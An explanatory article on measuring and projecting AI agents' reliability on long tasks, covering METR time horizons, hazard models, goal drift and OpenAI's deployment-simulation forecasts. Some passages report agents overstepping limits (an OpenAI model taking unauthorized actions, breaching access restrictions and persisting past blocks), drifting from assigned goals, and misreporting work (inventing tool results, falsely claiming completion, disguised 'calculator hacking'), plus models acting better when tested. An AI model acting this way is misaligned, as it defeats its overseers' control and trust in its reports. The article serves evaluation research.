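On METR's corrected curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.10, less than a third of what a constant hazard predicts. Applying Ord's multiplier to the 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

The ratio depends on the analysis, though. METR tried several curves, and also tried to adjust for errors in the human timings. To make that adjustment, it added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR is very unsure of the adjusted figures. The unadjusted figures marked "about" in the table follow from the percentage changes METR reports.

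| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |
| Logistic, adjusted for timing errors | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Same, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.19 |
| Constant hazard (prediction) | | | 0.32 |

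Timing errors lower the ratio because they make measured success rates differ less between short and long tasks. Agents will do surprisingly well at "eight-hour" tasks if METR lists a two-hour task as eight hours long, and surprisingly badly at "ten-minute" tasks if it lists a 40-minute task as ten minutes long. Both mistakes flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50% horizon.

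A few failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, so when a strong model fails some of them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to assign those failures a higher probability. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, which puts the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above 0.2.

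Every row of the table is below 0.32, which is some evidence against a constant hazard for this model but doesn't rule one out. Reasonable curves differ by a factor of about 1.5 in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and a factor of 2 in its 80% horizon. Pairing the lowest 50% figure with the highest 80% figure would give a ratio of around 0.3.

### Hazards that fall or rise

The Weibull model, which engineers use to study how long machine parts last, drops the assumption that the hazard is constant:

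S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ (lambda) stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes over time. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1, as for a product whose defects mostly show up in the first few days.

A falling hazard would mean that most of an agent's failures come early, perhaps because it misunderstood the request, and that an agent that gets through the first hour is likely to get through the second. A rising hazard would mean that small mistakes pile up until the work fails.

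Gus Hamilton, whose work METR cites, fitted the Weibull model to METR's data in January 2026. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model tested, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

Hamilton couldn't show that the Weibull curve was better than METR's logistic curve. On a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra complexity, the Weibull scored better for seven AI models and the logistic for seven. METR later tested the curves by predicting results on families of tasks it had left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models did best, and several others, including the Weibull, were close behind. The curves nearly coincide at success rates of roughly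 20% to 80%, where METR has plenty of data, and separate at the extremes, where it has little.

Both curves also give the low ratio. METR's own Weibull fit gives Opus 4.6 horizons of about 11 hours 10 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 8 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.10, which corresponds to a shape of about 0.5. After the adjustment for timing errors, the ratio rises to 0.18 and the shape to about 0.66. If that adjustment is roughly right, part of the apparent fall in the hazard comes from timing errors rather than the agent.

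A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also look like a falling hazard, for the reason Ord gives about people. Suppose nine tenths of an agent's tasks are of a kind it never fails, whatever their length, and on the rest it has a constant hazard with a half-life of ten minutes. It succeeds on 95% of ten-minute tasks and 90% of eight-hour tasks, because at eight hours it still completes all of the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones. The average hazard falls steeply with length even though the agent never becomes more reliable as it works. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which suggests that such mixtures are common.

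### From ten minutes to eight hours

Suppose a customer's agent succeeds on 95% of ten-minute tasks, and the customer now wants to give it tasks that take a person eight hours. They are 48 times as long. In the Weibull model, multiplying the length by 48 multiplies the logarithm of the success rate by 48^κ, so the projected success rate is

0.95^(48^κ)

With a constant hazard, the exponent is 48, about four times the exponent used to annualize an 11% January return to 242%. With a shape of 0.6 it is about 10, and with a shape of 0.37 it is about 4. The table shows what each assumption implies for eight-hour tasks, with one-hour tasks for comparison. It includes two logistic curves. One has a slope of 1, close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 implies, and the other has a slope of 0.6, close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6.

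| Assumed curve | Success at 10 minutes | At 1 hour | At 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1.2 (rising hazard) | 95% | 64% | 0.5% |
| Constant hazard (shape 1) | 95% | 74% | 9% |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 95% | 76% | 28% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 95% | 87% | 65% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 95% | 91% | 81% |

All six curves fit the ten-minute test result exactly, so the test can't help the customer choose among them. Depending on the curve, the customer would conclude that the agent fails nine in ten eight-hour tasks and is nearly useless for that work, or that it completes four in five and could be valuable.

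Running more short tasks would reduce the uncertainty about the ten-minute success rate, but not about which curve to use. If the 95% came from 190 successes in 200 independent tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97.6%, and the constant-hazard projection for eight hours would run from about 1% to 31%. With 20,000 ten-minute tasks, the range for each curve would be narrow, but it would still be around 9% for constant hazard and around 81% for another curve.

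Testing some longer tasks would help much more. With 100 independent one-hour tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a constant hazard (74% success) from a Weibull shape of 0.6 (86%). A logistic curve with a slope of 1 predicts 76% at one hour, too close to the constant hazard to distinguish, but it predicts three times as much success as the constant hazard at eight hours. The customer can only tell those two apart by testing tasks much closer to eight hours long.

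Success rates at several short task lengths may not show how success changes on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI systems rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, without assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A customer who tested tasks of 5, 10 and 20 minutes might therefore see the same success rate at all three and wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter for longer tasks either. The flat stretch most affects the estimates for systems from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall inside or near it. For the strongest systems, the new curves and the old ones nearly coincide.

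Nguyen and Fithian also warn against assuming that difficulty keeps rising at the same pace beyond the longest tasks in the data. For tasks that take a week or a month, the relationship could flatten again or steepen, and a model that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal the change.

Projections towards higher reliability are even more fragile than those towards longer tasks. Many customers need an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, and the curves fitted for Opus 4.6 give very different estimates of how long its tasks could then be. A constant hazard with a 12-hour half-life gives about ten minutes, METR's logistic curve about 19 seconds, and its Weibull curve about 8 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. By the rule of three, supporting a 99% success rate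 at a single task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, more than the 228 in METR's whole collection.

### Length is mixed with difficulty

METR's data show whether an agent passed each of many tasks and how long each task takes people. They don't show when an agent failed, although the word "hazard" suggests that they do. When Ord or Hamilton estimates the chance of failing in the sixth hour, the estimate comes from comparing tasks that take people five hours with tasks that take them six. An agent doesn't have to work for six hours on a six-hour task, and if it fails, it may have gone wrong in its first minute.

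Longer tasks in the collection also tend to be harder in ways that have little to do with length. A task that takes a person a minute may involve looking up a fact, while one that takes a day may involve training a machine learning model. An agent that lacks the knowledge to train the model will fail however carefully it works. Its success rate will decline with length just as it would if small errors accumulated, and METR's data can't separate the two explanations.

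If errors accumulate, the customer with the ten-minute tasks could have someone check the agent's work every half hour, catch mistakes early and expect much better results. But if the agent lacks a skill, frequent checks would only reveal the failure sooner.

Some long jobs are made up of separate short ones. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on the problems at once. For a job like that, the customer doesn't need a time horizon. If the eight-hour job consists of 48 separate ten-minute pieces, and failures are independent, the expected number of failed pieces is 2.4. The constant-hazard figure of 9% is then the chance that no piece fails, and the customer can redo any that do.

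METR's long tasks are meant to be different. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent doing such a task has chances to find and undo its mistakes, which would raise its success rate above 9%. But it must also keep track of the whole task, which no ten-minute task tests and which could lower its success rate.

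The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The November update added work that calls for more judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the new evaluations AI models designed for them useful, although METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

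The gap also appears in companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's tasks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the METR-based horizons were projected from the models' scores on other benchmarks. But a factor of 33 is larger than the gap between ten minutes and five hours, so a customer who chose the right curve could still be badly wrong about eight-hour jobs if the test tasks were tidier than the real ones.

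## Checking whether behaviour changes during a long run

METR's data show which tasks an agent failed, but not when in each run it went wrong. Grading long runs step by step would show this. If an agent is no more likely to fail at step 300 than at step 3, a customer can project from short runs with some confidence. If its failure rate rises during the run, short runs will make long ones look too safe, no matter how many short runs the customer tests.

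No general rule predicts how an agent will behave over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a baseline to test against, not a confirmed law. In one benchmark it describes, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it starts failing and rarely recovers.

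### Mistakes that stay in view

During a run, a language model bases each reply on its context, which is the text available to it at that point. The context includes the model's earlier replies and any mistakes in them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the effect of run length with a task whose steps are all equally hard. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

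They also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An old mistake therefore didn't count again, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone lowers accuracy to some extent. It fell further as they added more errors to the history.

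Length alone barely affected the larger models. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Planted errors in the history still made them worse, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation.

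Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, and their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Limiting the other models' context to the most recent turns also helped, but this works only when a task needs nothing older. The test task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

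*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning on 20 runs of a 400-step ledger task and scored several kinds of error separately. At each step the model received a record, added two numbers, updated a count of records and flagged any code it had seen before. The rate of first errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 1.9 per 1,000 steps before step 200 to 11 per 1,000 afterwards. Errors in processing the current record stayed at about 4 or 5 per 1,000, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. A single pass or fail score for each run would not have shown these differences.

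Part of the rise came from harder questions. A code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until step 300, and the model missed more of the codes that returned after long gaps. It got no worse at spotting codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps. But it also flagged new codes as repeats more often, going from once in 3,860 chances before step 200 to 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

Serval then added 10 to the model's count once, partway through each run. All 20 runs carried the wrong count forward. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 recovered within two steps.

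Carrying an old error forward is different from making new errors more often. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, separates the two. It attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to problems specific to long interactions. The largest group consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but relied on an earlier wrong result. In those cases, correcting one early result could repair many later ones.

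Errors can also accumulate in the work itself. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 successive edits to documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. The edits came in pairs, the second reversing the first, so a perfect model would end with the original document. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so the model saw the current document but none of its earlier replies. After 20 edits, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

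After two edits, GPT-5 had preserved 91.5% of the content and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 91.1%. If each later pair of edits had preserved the same share, about 41% and 39% would have remained after 20 edits. The actual figures were 48.3% and 64.1%, so the projection was too low for both models and did not show the large difference between them.

### When the user explains the task in pieces

Some of the drop in performance seen in long conversations has little to do with their length. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the user gave the whole instruction at once. Putting the same pieces in a single message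 preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

The models became much less consistent. Their score in a good conversation, the 90th percentile of repeated attempts, fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled. Models often guessed the missing details early and then kept using those guesses. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models, unlike the reasoning models in the running-total task.

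In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two turns hurt reliability about as much as splitting it across eight. The drop came with the second turn, and further turns added little to it. A developer who tests only single messages would miss this drop, but could find it with two-turn tests.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still do worse when a request is split across a conversation than when it comes in one complete message. They trained smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to answer in a split conversation as they would answer a complete message, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models keep their abilities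 but misjudge what the user wants.

### Forgotten instructions and shifting goals

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a rule given at the start of a run, such as "never modify production", can drop out of the context, or remain there but lose influence to more recent text.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models kept following rules during scripted conversations about debugging a web application. The models read eight formatting rules at the second turn. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. Compliance fell more for prohibitions than for requirements in three of the four models with detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.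 Failures increased with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns had almost no separate effect. For this kind of failure, words of context may therefore be a better unit of exposure than turns.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found the opposite pattern within single replies. While working on another task, models followed prohibitions such as "no commas" almost perfectly but often failed to follow instructions about how to end the reply. Developers therefore can't safely assume that one type of rule always lasts longer. A developer who depends on a particular rule needs to test it in runs as long as those the product will reach.

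In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents that reasoned at each turn rarely broke rules. When Qwen3-8B did not reason at each turn, keeping earlier reasoning in the context cut violations from about 5 to 1.5 per 100 decisions. In longer runs of 16 turns, keeping earlier reasoning helped even when the model also reasoned at each turn. Clearing the context can therefore remove useful reasoning along with old mistakes.

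An agent can also remember its instructions but gradually pursue something else, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximizing profits. News and emails pushed the agent towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, without telling it to switch. All four models drifted to some extent. When the agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one, they drifted more if the temporary phase was longer. Stating the original goal more forcefully greatly reduced drift. With that change, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

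Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the same models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history was longer and included a temporary goal. A 30-step test without an inherited history would miss this weakness, which matters wherever one model continues another's work.

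*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke their instructions more often under pressure that appealed to a value such as security. Violations also rose with the number of steps, but much less consistently.

### Repairing errors, and having more chances to make them

GPT-5.1's recovery shows that a bad start needn't ruin a run. A simple model shows how much repair can matter. Suppose that an agent's work is sound, and each step has a probability e of breaking it. Once the work is broken, each step has a probability r of repairing it. If bₙ is the chance that the work is broken after n steps, then

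bₙ₊₁ = bₙ(1 − r) + (1 − bₙ)e

As the run continues, the chance of broken work settles at e/(e + r), where new breakages balance repairs. If e is 1% and the agent never repairs anything, it is the 99% agent again, with a 63% chance of broken work after 100 steps. If r is 20%, the chance is 4.3% after 10 steps and never rises above 4.8%. Compounding the error rate from a short test would make this agent look useless for long tasks that it would usually complete. But the agent can repair only mistakes that can be undone, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, and not a payment it has already sent.

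A longer run also gives an agent more chances to do something harmful, even if the rate per step never changes. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an unwanted action, an agent that gives up after five attempts has a 0.5% chance of taking at least one, compared with 39% for an agent that tries 500 times.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes took actions its users hadn't authorized, including some that breached restrictions on its access. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. When something blocked the model, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

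OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to a bad outcome even when each step looks acceptable. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training to address this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks.

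The account gives no figures for the forgetting or for the improvement from training. OpenAI changed the monitoring and the users' controls as well as the training before restoring access, so the better record can't show how much the training contributed. The case is still direct evidence that evaluations built for shorter runs can miss failures that appear in longer ones. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the length of runs in deployment.

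### Comparing early segments with late ones

An agent's success rate can fall on longer tasks even if its behaviour doesn't change during the run. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests current models on writing code that simulates 3D scenes. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high as on short ones, as did Claude Fable 5.1 when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A constant 12% chance of failure per step would produce a similar fall. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model.

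Measuring the failure rate within runs separates the two explanations. The tester divides long runs into segments and counts only the first failure in each run. A segment's failure rate is the number of first failures in it divided by its steps at risk, meaning the steps that runs took in that segment before failing or ending.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to process invoices in 1,000 runs. Each run handles a batch of 100, 200, 300 or 400 invoices, with one step per invoice, and stops at its first failure. On average, a failed run stops halfway through a segment.

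| Segment | Runs starting it | First failures | Runs finishing at its end | Steps at risk | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–100 | 1,000 | 20 | 480 | 99,000 | 0.20 |
| Steps 101–200 | 500 | 20 | 230 | 49,000 | 0.41 |
| Steps 201–300 | 250 | 20 | 130 | 24,000 | 0.83 |
| Steps 301–400 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 9,000 | 2.22 |
| All | | 80 | 920 | 181,000 | 0.44 |

The failure rate rises elevenfold even though each segment has 20 failures, because far fewer runs reach the later segments. The average of 0.44 doesn't show this rise because more than half of the steps at risk come from the first segment.

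The firm now wants to know how often a 400-invoice batch will fail. Only 8% of all runs failed, but most of those batches were short. Compounding the average rate over 400 steps gives 16%. Multiplying the shares of runs that got through each segment gives

0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.69

so about 31% of 400-invoice batches would fail. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method. It handles runs that end early by counting them for as long as they last, instead of discarding them or treating them as complete successes.

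The method assumes that runs that leave early are otherwise like those that continue. That assumption would fail here if the firm's longest batches came from its messiest clients. The late segments would then have higher failure rates even if the agent never got worse. The firm can check this by measuring the failure rate in just the first 100 steps of the 400-invoice batches. If it is already about 2 per 1,000, those batches are harder from the start. If it is close to 0.2 per 1,000, the rise happens during the run. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) avoids this confusion by controlling task length and difficulty separately. Scores fell as either increased.

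Runs that a person stops need separate treatment, because people tend to stop runs that are going badly. If users cancelled 10 of the 130 runs recorded as finishing in the third segment, the firm can calculate that segment's rate twice, once counting the 10 as failures and once not. The rate would be between 0.83 and 1.25 per 1,000 steps.

The opposite problem occurs when mistakes lengthen a run instead of ending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The latest steps then come mostly from runs that had already gone wrong. Dividing runs by progress through the job, such as each quarter of the invoices, keeps the segments comparable.

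Sorting can also make a failure rate fall. In the document-editing experiment, a critical failure was a loss of at least 10 points in one pair of edits. Laban and colleagues reported how many runs had suffered one by various stages. From those figures we can calculate the chance, per pair of edits, that a run with no critical failure so far would have its first.

| Edits | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
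|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| 3–6 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| 7–10 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 11–14 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 15–20 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The models probably didn't become more careful. Documents that were easy to damage failed early, leaving more durable ones such as Python files. The edits also began to repeat, so the surviving documents often received a type of edit they had already survived.

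Counting only first failures also avoids counting one lasting error again at every later step. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each ledger step, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. On one of the two machines used, the count was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines (63%), although the chance of a first error was only 0.7% per step. Treating 63% as the failure rate per step would overstate how often a correct count went wrong.

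An automatic grader's mistakes can create a false trend or hide a real one. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models that judge agents' work were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error. People can check a sample of early and late steps to see whether the automatic grader has this problem. The late segments also need enough failures to estimate the failure rate. With 20 failures, the margin of error is about 44% of the rate, and with three it is larger than the rate. The tester can allow for errors that cluster within runs by resampling whole runs to calculate the margin, as Serval did.

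If the failure rate rises, restarting the agent halfway through some runs can help explain why. Each new session gets the current state of the work but not the old conversation. If the failure rate then returns to its early level, that suggests the accumulated context was the cause, while a rate that stays high suggests harder work or errors already in the files. Restarting may also be a remedy, since *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that several short sessions can outperform one long session on the same budget.

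Reminders are another possible remedy, but they need testing too. Gamage found that repeating the rules in time restored compliance. In the ledger task, a short reminder of the correct count worked well. But when Serval repeated the full rules before every step, the model had made an error in spotting repeated codes by step 25 in every run.

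## Comparing projections with what happened after release

A developer can run every check described so far before customers use the system. The most direct check on a projection is to measure the same behaviour in real use after release and compare the result with the projection. Stand-in deployments, like those Jones and colleagues used, only imitate this comparison.

### Why a measured rate goes out of date

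A model's failure rate can change when its mix of jobs changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeping agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary jobs and 5% of tax returns. If tax returns make up 2% of its jobs in January, it fails on about 0.2% of all jobs. If they make up 20% in April, it fails on about 1.1%, more than five times as often.

Developers also change a product after release by rewriting the system prompt, adjusting safeguards or connecting new tools, often without renaming the model.

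Attackers also adapt to the new model. Many of the attacks in the first week after release may be ones people wrote for the previous model, and these are weak evidence about the attacks that arrive a month later.

A rate can also be wrong from the start if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would with a real user.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI published a method in June 2026 that deals with several of these problems by testing a new model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

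1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, including the current model's earlier replies, and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team hasn't tracked before.
4. The team fixes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, in this case another language model with written instructions, and counts how many replies it flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
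5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The team can take a conversation in which a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time, give it to GPT-5.4, and grade the new answer, which the user never sees. Because the sample is random, the team can expect a rate of 1 in 100,000 replayed messages to be the same in use, without the correction required for Broadwater's risky prompts.

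The method grades only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have responded to that reply or what the model would have done next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. Replay also can't show how attackers would adapt to a new model, since GPT-5.4 receives the same wording that was written to get past GPT-5.2.

The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary chat. OpenAI uses deployment simulation alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

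### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team replayed conversations users had with GPT-5.2 between 11 December and 31 January. It then measured the real rates in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, days 7 to 21 after release.

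The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. On 20 April it replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and it first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, although the model had been in use for weeks by then.

The table compares some of the forecasts with the real rates, all per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for the answer.

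| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
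| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate and another four were within a factor of five. The remaining forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

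Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a crude forecast could score almost as well, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues used that simple forecast as their main baseline and did not beat it. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, so a forecast that misses many real cases scores much worse. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the deficit, and without it the two methods would be almost tied.

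An earlier version of the comparison made the simulation look better because someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

Deployment simulation beat the old rate more often where behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer to the real rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This is partly because the old rate must be a good forecast wherever little changed. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which behaviours those will be. But the simulation can predict a change, which the old rate can't. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the real rate.

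The team also compared its forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across the three releases, the rate of a particular kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, about as often as random guessing would be.

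Deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine kinds of content. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and it doesn't count the result as confirmation. With the forecasts registered before release, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

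### Errors from the simulation and errors from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users send different messages after release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The messages in that replay match real use, so any difference from the real rate must come mainly from the simulation. Comparing the replay of GPT-5.4's conversations with the replay of GPT-5.2's isolates the effect of the change in messages.

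The two errors multiply. Suppose a behaviour really occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, a replay of the new traffic gives 10, and a replay of the old traffic gives 8. The simulation is too low by a factor of 4, and using old traffic lowers the figure by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. The errors can also partly cancel, which makes a forecast look better than it should. If the old traffic had given 20, the forecast would have been too low by only a factor of 2, even though the simulation was still too low by a factor of 4.

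For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have missed by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance can't explain the calculator hacking result. At the real rate, about 70 replies would have shown the behaviour in the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations the team used, but the forecast corresponds to three or four. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

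Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would solve that problem, but the model could then cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

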